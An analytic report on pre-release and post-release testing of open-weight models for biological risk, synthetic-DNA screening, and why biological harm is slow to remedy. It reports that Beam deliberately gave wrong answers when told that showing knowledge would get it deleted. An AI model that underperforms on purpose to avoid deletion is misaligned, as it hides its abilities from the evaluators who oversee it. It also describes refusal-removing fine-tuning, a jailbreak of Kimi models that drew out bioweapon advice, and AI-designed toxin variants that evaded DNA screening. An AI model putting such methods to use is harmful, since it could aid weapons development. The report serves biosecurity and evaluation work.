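Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes a form of worst-case testing that the AI company did before releasing its open-weight models Inkling and Inkling-Small. The company ran its own tests and gave four outside organisations early access. FAR.AI looked for dangerous capabilities in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The others examined general misuse, the treatment of vulnerable users, and signs that the models might scheme or sabotage work. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests, then tested them for dangerous knowledge and skills.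 It found that these versions gave no new uplift and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk.

Thinking Machines' test was narrower than OpenAI's. The company describes training the models to stop refusing, but not training them to become better at biology. The result therefore covers an attacker who removes the refusals and then uses the model as it is. A skilled team that spent months improving the model might get further.

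Thinking Machines considered whether its model, Inkling, makes an existing ability easier to use, which test scores tend to miss. Inkling can work with images and sound, and people can customise it easily, so it might be more helpful in practice than another model with the same score. The company judged that this did not meaningfully broaden access to dangerous capabilities, since people could already download models at least as strong. It gave no biology scores to support the comparison, but another developer has since published some.

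### Beam and twelve other open models

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) details the biological knowledge of current open-weight models. Beam, the company's first open-weight model, has about 501 billion parameters. Reflection compared it with 12 others, including Inkling and gpt-oss-120b, and ran every automated test three times on each model. Four of the tests, all from SecureBio, measure knowledge and reasoning.

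| Test | Subject | Expert reference | Beam | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Routine laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting | 33% | 48.5% | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| World-Class Biology | Advanced research problems | 14% | 37.9% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |
| Virology Capabilities Test, text only | Practical virology and troubleshooting | 21.1% | 52.0% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2) |
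| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Laboratory work with pathogens of concern | 31% | 61.0% | 61.0% (Beam) |

The expert figures are only a rough guide, since on some of the tests each expert answered just the questions in their own field. But even the weakest of the 13 models scored 48.3 per cent on the pathogen test, well above the expert reference of 31 per cent. Leading open-weight models now commonly outscore specialists on written biology questions.

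The order of the models means much less. Five of them scored within one percentage point of each other on the pathogen test, which has only 100 questions, so Beam's first place could easily be chance. Inkling's results fit Thinking Machines' description of a model comparable to its rivals, although it came second on the virology test with 55.5 per cent.

Reflection also gave the models software tools and two kinds of DNA design task, both relevant to obtaining genetic material that suppliers control. On one task, Beam succeeded in 82.1 per cent of its completed attempts and solved all ten problems at least once. The other measured whether a model could get sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers use. Beam averaged 27.9 per cent on it, and Kimi K3 scored highest with 46.2 per cent. Beam's average rose to 51.6 per cent when Reflection counted only the best of its three attempts at each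 problem. Nobody ordered any DNA, so these scores do not show that a real supplier would have accepted the designs or that the designs would have worked.

On a test of whether 13 models decline dangerous biological requests, Beam refused 64.6 per cent of the high-risk ones. Only Muse Glimmer refused more, at 77.1 per cent, and ten of the models refused fewer than 36 per cent. The test used the models as published, before anyone had modified them to remove the refusals.

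The company then ran a small trial in which twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. The exercise was entirely on paper. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, and a specialist marked their plans against 14 criteria. Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The average score was 0.4 for Beam and 6.6 for Kimi K3, but one participant, who scored 56, accounted for about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total.

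The trial cannot establish Reflection AI's conclusion that neither model offers novices material uplift. Measuring uplift requires a comparison group without a model, and every participant had one. The groups were also very small, and an outlier may be the most important result for safety. If one novice in ten could get much further than the rest, a median score of zero would not show it.

Reflection judged that Beam adds an immaterial amount to the biological capability of existing open-weight models. The scores reasonably support that judgment, since Beam leads on only one test, and by a negligible margin. But they are not worst-case results, because Reflection ran the models with their recommended settings and counted a refusal as a wrong answer on most of the knowledge tests. Strengthened versions of the same models might score higher, and some might improve more than others.

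### Why the result is a lower bound

A worst-case test finds the best score among the modifications that the testers tried. If *T* is the set of modifications they tried, and *A* is the larger set that anyone could ever try, then

best score in *T* ≤ best score in *A*.

Apart from random measurement error, the test therefore gives a lower bound on what people could get out of the model. How close that bound is to the true maximum depends on the testers' skill, budget and tools.

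Wallace and colleagues list several reasons their test may have fallen short of the worst case. Their training data was fairly small and covered only some of the relevant skills. The model had simple tools, and more elaborate software or a combination of several models might have achieved more. OpenAI had also filtered hazardous material out of the original training data, and the researchers did not test the effect of adding it back.

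OpenAI tested one easy way to get more from the model, which was to have it answer the same question many times and take the most common answer, but this didn't improve results further. The model also fell short of expert level at finding errors, despite being trained for that purpose. Both results suggest that some gains were hard to obtain in 2025. OpenAI had better training methods than nearly any attacker, so its result may well have exceeded what most malicious groups could have achieved that year.

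That advantage shrinks with time. The weights that OpenAI published in August 2025 have not changed, but training methods, biological data and the software that people can attach to a model keep improving. A group working in 2027 could use techniques that the original testers did not have, so a model that passed every test before release may later turn out to be hazardous.

A model may also have a reason to perform below its ability. In a separate experiment, Reflection told models that having advanced knowledge would lead to their deletion, and Beam gave wrong answers to some questions that it could otherwise answer. A second model that monitored its responses detected this with high accuracy. Testers can therefore look for such behaviour, but a low score alone does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

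The lower bound applies to test scores, and a strengthened model could score very well without enabling anyone to make a weapon, because real weapons work also takes materials, equipment, practice and time. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal danger but "cannot show that [a system] is safe". Krueger is right that tests cannot show safety. His claim that they can reveal danger is too generous to written biology tests, which can reveal worrying knowledge without showing how much harm it would allow.

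The tests still help a developer decide whether to publish the weights. If a modest effort produces a model that gives novices serious help, the developer has strong grounds for keeping the weights private. The developer has some reason for confidence if a well-equipped team tries hard and its model still gives novices little help, and the harder the team tried, the stronger that reason is. A favourable result is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also describes the effort behind it.

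Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker they have in mind before they begin testing, including the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. This would stop developers from choosing a convenient attacker after seeing the results. Medical researchers commit to an analysis before a trial for a similar reason. Specifying the attacker would also make studies easier to compare. OpenAI described its imagined attacker's skills and budget, but Thinking Machines published no such description for Inkling.

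A test on OpenAI's scale would be too expensive for many universities and small companies, so requiring one before every release would favour the largest developers. Outside specialists could spread some of the cost by testing many models with the same tools and staff. They would have to keep the strengthened versions secure, since a leak would give attackers a model that was ready to use. OpenAI withheld its altered model and only outlined its methods for similar reasons, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how close the study came to the worst case.

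Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, argue that most current testing practices suit hosted models and don't account for the particular risks of open weights. They call their proposed alternatives "proportional evaluation". They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met all of the first four approaches and most met none of them.

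## How a biological hazard can come to light after release

A developer's pre-release testing ends when it publishes the weights, but other people can test them for years afterward. In April 2026, SecureBio had eight days to examine pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI hosts that model, so the company can still restrict it if someone finds a problem later.

A downloaded model can become more dangerous even though the weights in the file stay the same. Researchers may devise a test for an ability that the model always had. Users may also give the model better instructions, new software, more training or scientific papers that did not exist when the developer tested it.

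### New tests of old models

SecureBio published its Virology Capabilities Test in April 2025. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the first model to beat the median expert was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, which came out in February 2024. The public therefore had access to this ability for 14 months before SecureBio published the evidence.

SecureBio had not expected this result, and the scientists best placed to notice the ability were not using the models. When SecureBio asked some of the virologists who took part about an assistant with such scores, almost all thought it would greatly speed up their research, but none was using a language model at work.

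Google could have tightened Gemini's filters in response. But people could already download several capable open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had released earlier that month. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives Maverick's score on 101 text-only questions from the virology test as 27.3 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for experts. The margin of error was 7.4 points, so this does not establish that Maverick outperformed the experts. Its lead was clearer on SecureBio's test of routine molecular biology, where it scored 41.8 per cent and experts 33 per cent.

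OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored much higher on the virology questions, at 40.7 per cent. But the test was available before OpenAI released that model in August 2025, so OpenAI could use it when deciding whether to release the weights. Maverick had already been released when the test was published.

Meta reported these scores while assessing Code World Model, another of its models, which writes computer code. Meta used Maverick as one of three models to represent what people could already download. Code World Model generally scored at or below the level of those three, so Meta judged that publishing it was unlikely to add much risk. Evidence of a model's ability that emerges after its release therefore raises the baseline for judging the next release.

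Developers sometimes test their competitors' models too. While OpenAI was studying gpt-oss, other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and OpenAI added both to its biology tests. It found that no open model was consistently ahead of the others. If that is still true, a hazard found in one leading open model probably exists in several, and delisting one of them would achieve little.

Refusals can delay the discovery of a model's ability. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90 per cent of the questions in SecureBio's pathogen test, but it outscored GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Those questions may have been easier than the rest, so the result is a poor guide to what the model knows. Anyone who trains the refusals out of an open-weight model can find out what that model knows.

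### Brent and McKelvey's study of Llama 3.1

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too much on the assumption that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, which makes a model that can only give written advice look fairly safe. They think written advice can take people much further than that.

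One paper begins with people who succeeded at complex technical work without formal training, including a Norwegian ultranationalist who made explosives in 2011. It also reviews past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses, which suggest that text can convey much of the work. It uses these cases to list what a project needs to succeed, such as obtaining materials and carrying out procedures, and examines whether a model can explain each part.

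Brent and McKelvey then conversed with three models from 2024: ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B. They concluded that all three could accurately guide a user through reconstructing live poliovirus, which they treated as a test case for other viruses. The first version of their paper appeared in June 2025, nearly a year after Meta published Llama's weights.

The study is good evidence that the models could give accurate advice, but such conversations cannot show whether a beginner could follow it, or how much the same person could have achieved with a search engine. The comparison with explosives is also imperfect, because living cells can die or become contaminated for reasons that a beginner cannot see.

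If the conclusion is right, OpenAI and Anthropic could still restrict their models, but Meta could not restrict the copies of Llama that people had downloaded. Brent and McKelvey recommend better tests, which could guide the safety training of future models, but they acknowledge that such tests may already come too late to make much difference.

### Better prompts, tools and agent software

A model's score depends partly on the instructions and software that people use with it. Meta demonstrated this with a set of questions that can each usually be answered from one particular scientific paper. The models scored much higher when Meta gave them a search tool stocked with the relevant papers, although their weights had not changed. The test was generous, because a real user would have to find the right papers first.

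Even small changes to the instructions can affect how well a model performs. Meta tried several system prompts with Code World Model and found that the model did best on written biology questions with no system prompt. After release, users will try many more combinations of prompts and tools than a developer has time to test.

Test conditions can also be stricter than real ones. When Wallace and colleagues let models search the web, they blocked some sites, including a public collection of laboratory protocols, so the models couldn't look up the answers. This made the test fairer, but someone running a downloaded model at home can let it search the whole web.

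Agent software can add to a model's capabilities by letting it plan a task, run programs and correct its own mistakes. A person who downloaded a model in 2025 can connect it to an agent program from 2026.

### Fine-tuning on new data

Fine-tuning can teach a model information that its developer left out or never had, such as new experimental results. There is little public evidence so far that this produces large gains in biology. In OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss, extra training on biological problems produced smaller gains than removing refusals and adding web search.

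Other developers have not tested this route. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment of Code World Model because it assumed that an attacker would not be an expert in developing language models. That may be true of most attackers, but they could use a fine-tuned version shared by someone more skilled. Meta plans to explore tests of malicious fine-tuning in future.

Better data could make fine-tuning more dangerous. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, describe experts' concern about data that link a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. Training models on such data could make it easier to create dangerous pathogens. If a laboratory published a large collection of such data next year, people could use it to train models they downloaded this year. Controlling the most hazardous data is therefore one of the few ways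 to limit this danger after a release.

### Biological design tools and new science

A language model and a biological design tool that each look acceptable alone can be more dangerous together, because the language model can operate the tool for an untrained user. But each developer usually has reason to test only its own product, and one of the two may not exist when the other comes out.

SecureBio has built tests for such combinations. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) report in *2025 in Review* that AI agents can use protein design tools effectively but are inconsistent on projects with several steps. GPT-5.5 later showed a strong understanding of these tools in SecureBio's tests. It refused most of the tasks so often that SecureBio could conclude little about its skill, though some refusals contained part of the answer. An attacker with an open-weight model could train away the refusals, so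 the main obstacle in the computational work would be the agent's inconsistency, which better software may reduce.

AI design tools can already help create working organisms. In August 2026, according to Bettelheim and Owens, a Stanford team reported using generative AI to design a synthetic virus unlike any seen in nature. The virus infects bacteria, and making it took a skilled team. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), describes the gap between what AI can do on a computer and what people can do in a laboratory as a significant constraint.

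New scientific papers can also make an old model more useful. A model's knowledge stops when its training ends, but a user can give it a later paper and ask for an explanation. In Meta's experiment with the search tool, the models did far better with the papers than from memory.

However, a paper that makes a model more useful may help people without a model just as much. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices a difficult virology design problem and the key scientific paper. Those with language models averaged 53.4 per cent, and those with only the internet averaged 58.2 per cent, a difference too small to be meaningful. The result is tentative because some models refused to help and the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, but it suggests that new science can increase the overall danger while adding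 little to the danger from the model itself.

### The warning about Kimi

In September 2026, the security company Mindgard reported that it had bypassed the safeguards of two Kimi models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI and obtained advice on making biological weapons. Mindgard had emailed Moonshot on 27 July, according to bdnews24.com's *Chinese AI Kimi gives bioweapons advice after researchers crack its safety limits* (2026). It wrote again a week later, but says Moonshot replied only after the BBC asked it for comment in September. Moonshot then began an internal review and said its models had refused such requests at a high rate in its own tests.

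One of the two models was a version of Kimi K3. Moonshot had released K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July, the day Mindgard sent its first email. The dates for K3 come from UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American government institutes that test AI, which covered cyberattacks but not biology. If Moonshot had not yet published the weights and had read the email at once, it might still have been able to delay publishing them.

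Moonshot could still add filters to its own service, ask other hosts to do the same and publish a retrained version. But it could not change the copies of Kimi that people had already downloaded.

Mindgard's finding is better evidence of weak safeguards than of a new biological danger. Its founder called the jailbroken model "inventive and creative", but the model's advice could be creative and still be wrong. Reflection AI's comparison, in which K3 led on two of the four written biology tests, is better evidence of what the model knows.

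### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers have to watch beginners use a model's advice to find out whether it helps them in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of this kind with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions.

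The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The first group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using such models before the groups were separated.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a substitute. They received goals but no methods, and had to work out which materials to request. The judges did not know which group each participant belonged to.

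The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). The trial therefore found no sign that the models helped beginners complete the work.

So few people finished that the trial could have missed a substantial effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models reducing the success rate by about three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

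The models seemed to help more with parts of the work. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 per cent of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the others. This difference was just short of statistical significance overall, but it was significant among people who attended at least 35 sessions. The group with models also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and more of its members reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

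Hong and colleagues then combined the results from all five tasks and estimated that success at a typical task of this kind would be 1.42 times as likely with a model, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit, but they chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

Records of the participants' activity help explain why the benefit was not larger. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. The models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often made mistakes on tasks that required specific genetic sequences and materials. Over the eight weeks, the people using the models came to think less of them, while those without access grew more confident that models would have helped.

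The result applies to beginners who worked alone for a limited time. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biological subjects. It provides little evidence about experienced scientists, who might ask better questions and notice more of a model's mistakes.

The trial is also relevant to the argument about tacit knowledge. Nine of the 153 beginners completed the central tasks, including five who had no language model. This supports Brent and McKelvey's view that people can learn such work without formal training, but it does not support the idea that the models of 2025 enabled the beginners to succeed.

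### Novices working on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found a much larger effect when novices worked on biological problems at a computer. Ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written questions, sometimes with language models and sometimes without. Another 47 people, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer tasks either with or without them. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

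Access to models multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 4.16 (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), raising accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices with models averaged 27.7 per cent, novices without them 5.1 per cent, and experts who could use the internet 22.2 per cent. On the pathogen test, the corresponding averages were 41.3, 10.4 and 31 per cent.

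The study has several weaknesses. The written results come from only ten people, though each answered many questions. Participants knew whether they had a model, which could have affected their effort and confidence. A few found questions from two of the eight sets online, and the researchers could not entirely rule out that people in the comparison group secretly used models.

Zhang and colleagues also found that 89.6 per cent of the people with models gave no sign of difficulty overcoming safeguards. They take this as evidence that safeguards hardly hinder misuse. But the virology questions cover standard methods that scientists use for beneficial work, so people may not have had to overcome any safeguards to get answers.

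### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies used leading models from mid-2025, so differences between model generations do not explain the results. The most obvious difference is that participants in one study only had to write a correct answer, while those in the other had to make an experiment work. If only 7 per cent of beginners can manage the hardest practical step, better advice about the other steps cannot raise the overall success rate above 7 per cent.

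The choice of questions also matters. SecureBio removed questions from the virology test that non-experts could answer by searching the web. The test therefore measures rare knowledge well, but it puts people who have only the web at a disadvantage. In the laboratory trial, the comparison group could watch videos of the techniques they needed, and both groups found the videos very useful.

Both results can be right, because the models of 2025 gave beginners much better answers to difficult questions, but those answers did little to help them finish a long practical project. The laboratory trial is more relevant for judging biological danger. The computer study applies more to tasks done entirely on a screen, such as planning and design.

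The laboratory result could change with better models. Some of the participants' trouble came from wrong genetic sequences and materials, mistakes that a more capable model might avoid. By November 2026, Reflection's open-weight Beam succeeded in most of its completed attempts at a DNA design task that required related skills. Better advice may be less help to people who fail because they handle cells badly.

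Scores on written tests have risen since the trial. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent on the full virology test in 2025. GPT-5.5 reached 52 per cent in April 2026 and beat every expert who had taken the test, according to SecureBio. On tests of cyberattacks, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind hosted ones, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The gap may be different in biology.

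People could also get more out of the models they already have. In the computer study, the best language model alone scored 49.2 per cent on the molecular biology test, while novices who could consult several models averaged only 25.3 per cent, so the novices evidently missed much of the help available to them. Someone who learned to use the models better, or wrote software that did so, could close part of that gap without changing the weights.

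A new trial might not find a large effect. Beginners might still fail for practical reasons, and Mueller and Donoughe regard the link between test scores and real-world risk as an open question. But a developer who used the 2025 trial to justify publishing a 2026 model would be relying on evidence about different models and less experienced users.

### Finding an ability and finding an attack

Researchers can discover that a model has a dangerous ability without knowing whether anyone has used that ability. They can test for it on their own copy of the weights, but finding misuse requires evidence of what other people have done. For a hosted model, much of that evidence is in the provider's records.

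Anthropic used such records to investigate the five cases of worrying biological research that it disclosed in September 2026. Bettelheim and Owens quote its conclusion that the cases were evidence of research linked to "state actors of concern", and not of an imminent biological threat made possible by Claude. Even with records, Anthropic found it hard to tell what the researchers intended. It argues that providers can't find misuse without keeping some data on how people use their models.

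When people run a model on their own machines, no provider has such records. Investigators would have to learn of the misuse another way, perhaps from a tip-off, a suspicious order for materials or a computer the police had seized.

This makes the absence of reported attacks less reassuring for open weights. In an invented example, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone is misusing a model, and monitoring would detect the misuse 60 per cent of the time. If monitoring finds nothing, the chance of misuse falls to about 4 per cent. Without monitoring, if other sources would reveal misuse only 5 per cent of the time, a lack of reports lowers the chance only to about 9.5 per cent. A lack of reports is always weaker evidence when fewer people are in a position to notice misuse.

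Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, and the computer scientist Alan Woodward have called for more effort to identify and prosecute people who misuse AI. With open weights, that work has to rely on evidence from outside the model. Mueller and Donoughe describe one possible source, an AI tool that SecureBio helped build for a system that looks for worrying genetic sequences in biological samples. The tool picks out the most important ones for experts to examine. A system like this could reveal an unusual pathogen without any record of how someone made it, but only once the pathogen was in the samples.

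## Why biological harm cannot be patched like software

After a new pathogen is found, people remain exposed until researchers develop a defence and health workers deliver it to one person after another. A software company can write a single fix and send it to every affected machine within hours, although many owners install it late. The WannaCry attack of May 2017 spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026) describes biological vulnerabilities as "drastically harder to patch", and the dates of the COVID-19 pandemic show which steps cause the delay.

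### From the first cases to a vaccine

Doctors first have to notice that something unusual is happening, which is hard when the early cases look like a familiar illness. Health officials in Wuhan reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on 31 December 2019, by which time some patients had been ill for weeks. Chinese scientists then quickly identified the cause and published the virus's genome on 11 January 2020, which let other laboratories design tests without a sample of the virus. The American company Moderna and its government partners had settled on a vaccine design by 13 January, and the first volunteer received the vaccine on 16 March.

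Trials took up most of the remaining time. Researchers give a new vaccine to small groups to check its safety and choose a dose, then to a much larger group to see whether it prevents disease. They cannot hurry the large trial much, because enough volunteers must first catch the disease in ordinary life. Pfizer and BioNTech began their large trial in late July, enrolled more than 43,000 people and announced the first results on 9 November. The United Kingdom authorised the vaccine on 2 December, 326 days after the genome appeared.

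Regulators want strong evidence before they allow a vaccine, because it goes into healthy people and doctors cannot take it out again. An engineer, by contrast, can test a software fix on spare machines and remove it if it fails.

Manufacturers saved months by making doses before they had trial results, accepting that they might have to throw the doses away. Delivery was slower. Pfizer's vaccine needed storage at about −70°C, and each person needed two doses three weeks apart. The first British patient outside a trial received a dose on 8 December 2020. By the end of 2021, fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any COVID-19 vaccine, so the exposure window closed much later for some people than for others.

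Existing drugs can help sooner. By June 2020 a British trial had found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked, saved lives among the sickest patients. New drugs took longer. US regulators did not authorise the antiviral pill Paxlovid until December 2021.

COVID-19 was in some ways a favourable case for vaccine development. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years and knew which part of the virus to target. By contrast, four decades of research have not produced a licensed vaccine against HIV. But a team starting today would have advantages that nobody had in 2020, including factories and regulators experienced with the messenger-RNA technology behind the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines.

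### The 100 Days Mission

After COVID-19, governments, companies and health organisations adopted the 100 Days Mission, a target of making tests, treatments and vaccines available within 100 days of identifying a pandemic threat. Meeting that target for COVID-19 would have meant having a vaccine by 20 April 2020, counting from the publication of the genome. According to *100 Days Mission*, published by the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), a faster response could have prevented nearly 800 million infections and over 15 million hospital stays by the end of 2021 in lower-middle-income countries alone.

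The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, which tracks progress, judged the target "not yet achievable in many areas" in its *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026). Part of the problem is that funding for research on tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year, and treatments lost the most. The US government has since closed several programmes, including a network of centres that looked for antiviral drugs.

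For many virus families, promising laboratory work has not led to products ready for patients. Test developers struggle to get samples, and regulators in different countries follow different rules. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat also warns that governments have done too little to test their arrangements for starting a rapid response.

Defences are also improving. African countries are expanding vaccine manufacturing and aligning their drug regulations. AI is helping scientists design vaccines and find new uses for existing drugs. Many biological design tools have open weights, and wide access to them may shorten the wait for a defence.

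Even a response that met the 100-day vaccine target would leave people exposed for longer than that. The 100 days start when someone identifies the threat, so they exclude any time the pathogen spreads unnoticed. They end when a vaccine becomes available, which may be long before most people receive it.

### Updating the checks on synthetic DNA

Engineers can patch some biological defences much as they patch software, such as the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Laboratories usually buy this DNA from companies that make it to order, and many of these companies use software to compare each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.

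Comparing sequences has a weakness, because two proteins with different sequences can have the same shape and do the same job. In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, began to wonder whether someone could use AI design tools to exploit this. He and a colleague, Bruce Wittmann, used freely available tools to generate thousands of altered versions of the toxin ricin on a computer. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* likens the method to paraphrasing a sentence, which changes the words but keeps the meaning. Two large suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped test the designs against the screening software, which failed to detect them.

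The researchers treated the discovery like a newly found software flaw. They took advice from Microsoft's cybersecurity staff, brought in people who could help fix the problem and kept the details confidential while they worked. The group took ten months to develop an update and distribute it to DNA companies around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues published the results in *Science* in October 2025, two years after the project began, in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*.

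By then the team had generated roughly 76,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. The original software flagged nearly all the natural proteins but missed many of the altered versions. After the update it still missed about 3 per cent, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. Nobody made the proteins, so it is unclear how many of the designs, including those the software missed, would have worked. James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at Twist, said the number of people who have tried to order harmful proteins is "close to zero".

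Later tests of the updated software were fairly reassuring. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) examined whether four screening programs could recognise an altered protein from short pieces of its gene. Two did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two did better. Separate laboratory work with harmless proteins suggests that today's design tools struggle to change a protein enough to escape the updated checks while keeping it working.

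Better design tools could overcome that difficulty. Wittmann and colleagues expect existing screening software to become ineffective if such tools can produce working proteins that hardly resemble natural ones. Several groups are developing software that predicts what a sequence does, but none of it is ready for everyday use.

The episode is encouraging for anyone worried about open weights. The design tools were already public and nobody could recall them, so the team updated the software that suppliers use to screen orders. It could do this in ten months because the update had to reach only a limited number of companies rather than everyone at risk. But the update closes only one route to harm, and it works only at suppliers that screen their orders.

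### Where the law requires screening

Many suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids may not screen at all. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the others may screen without publicising it, and the count gives small and large suppliers equal weight. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that major suppliers commonly do screen.

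| Place | Position on screening |
|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding, in full force from October 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary, under guidance issued in October 2024 |
| European Union | Voluntary for now; a proposed law would make it compulsory and may pass in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Voluntary for now; a bill to make it compulsory has stalled |
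| China and India | No national policy, though major Chinese suppliers belong to a voluntary industry scheme |

France is an intermediate case. Its lists of controlled pathogens and toxins now include synthetic genetic material, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that the government has not told suppliers how to screen orders.

The White House issued the American policy on 5 November 2026. Researchers with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified DNA suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from more for up to five years. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills in both houses of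 Congress would extend screening further. The policy's duties fall on DNA suppliers and their customers, and not necessarily on AI developers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026).

Biosecurity researchers have welcomed the policy but see gaps in it. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of coverage in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules on laboratory machines that make DNA apply only to new machines, and that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it from a supplier.

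Companies that screen can also make mistakes. In a test that Zakaria and colleagues describe, 36 of 38 suppliers sent parts of the 1918 influenza virus's genome to a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 participating suppliers that were members of the main industry screening group. A software update would not by itself correct a supplier's failure to check who its customer is.

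Each future update would be more valuable if more suppliers screened their orders. The think tank IFP estimates that the risk would fall meaningfully only if about 80 per cent of commercial suppliers did so. American law could also affect foreign suppliers, who would have to comply to sell in the United States. Mehta and Hopkins think requirements for the whole American market could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of the world's orders.

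The industry largely supports mandatory screening. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA manufacturers in asking Congress to require it.

### The cost of losing both remedies

A rough formula shows how much the length of the exposure window matters:

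expected loss ≈ attack rate × loss per attack × exposure window.

The attack rate is the number of attacks per month that the model adds to those that would happen anyway. The window closes when access ends or a defence is in place, whichever comes first.

In an invented example, a model adds an average of 0.001 attacks a month. If a provider hosts the model and closes access within a week, the added risk lasts about 0.23 months and the expected number of attacks is about 0.0002. If the weights are public, only a defence can end the added risk, and one that takes 24 months to develop and deploy gives 0.024 expected attacks, about a hundred times as many. If each attack killed 10,000 people, the expected deaths would be about 2 with the hosted model and 240 with open weights.

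The result changes if a defence is available after only one month, as it might be for a flaw in software.

| Expected attacks | Defence after 1 month | Defence after 24 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, closed after a week | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| Open weights | 0.001 | 0.024 |

The provider of the hosted model ends access before either defence arrives, so a slow defence does not lengthen the window for attacks. With open weights, nobody can end access. A fast defence still keeps the expected number of attacks fairly low, but the number is much higher if the defence is slow. The danger is then doubly irreversible in that society loses both remedies, and the resulting harm can be far more than twice as great.

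### How far the estimate holds

The hundredfold difference depends on the provider learning of the hazard immediately. If nobody discovers it for six months, the window for the hosted model grows to a little over six months. The window for open weights grows to 30 months if work on the defence begins only after the discovery. The expected number of attacks is then about 0.006 for the hosted model and 0.030 for open weights, a fivefold difference. Hosting is still safer, but much of its advantage depends on the provider looking for misuse and finding it early. The advantage shrinks further if users get the help they need before the shutdown, or if they can download an equally capable model elsewhere.

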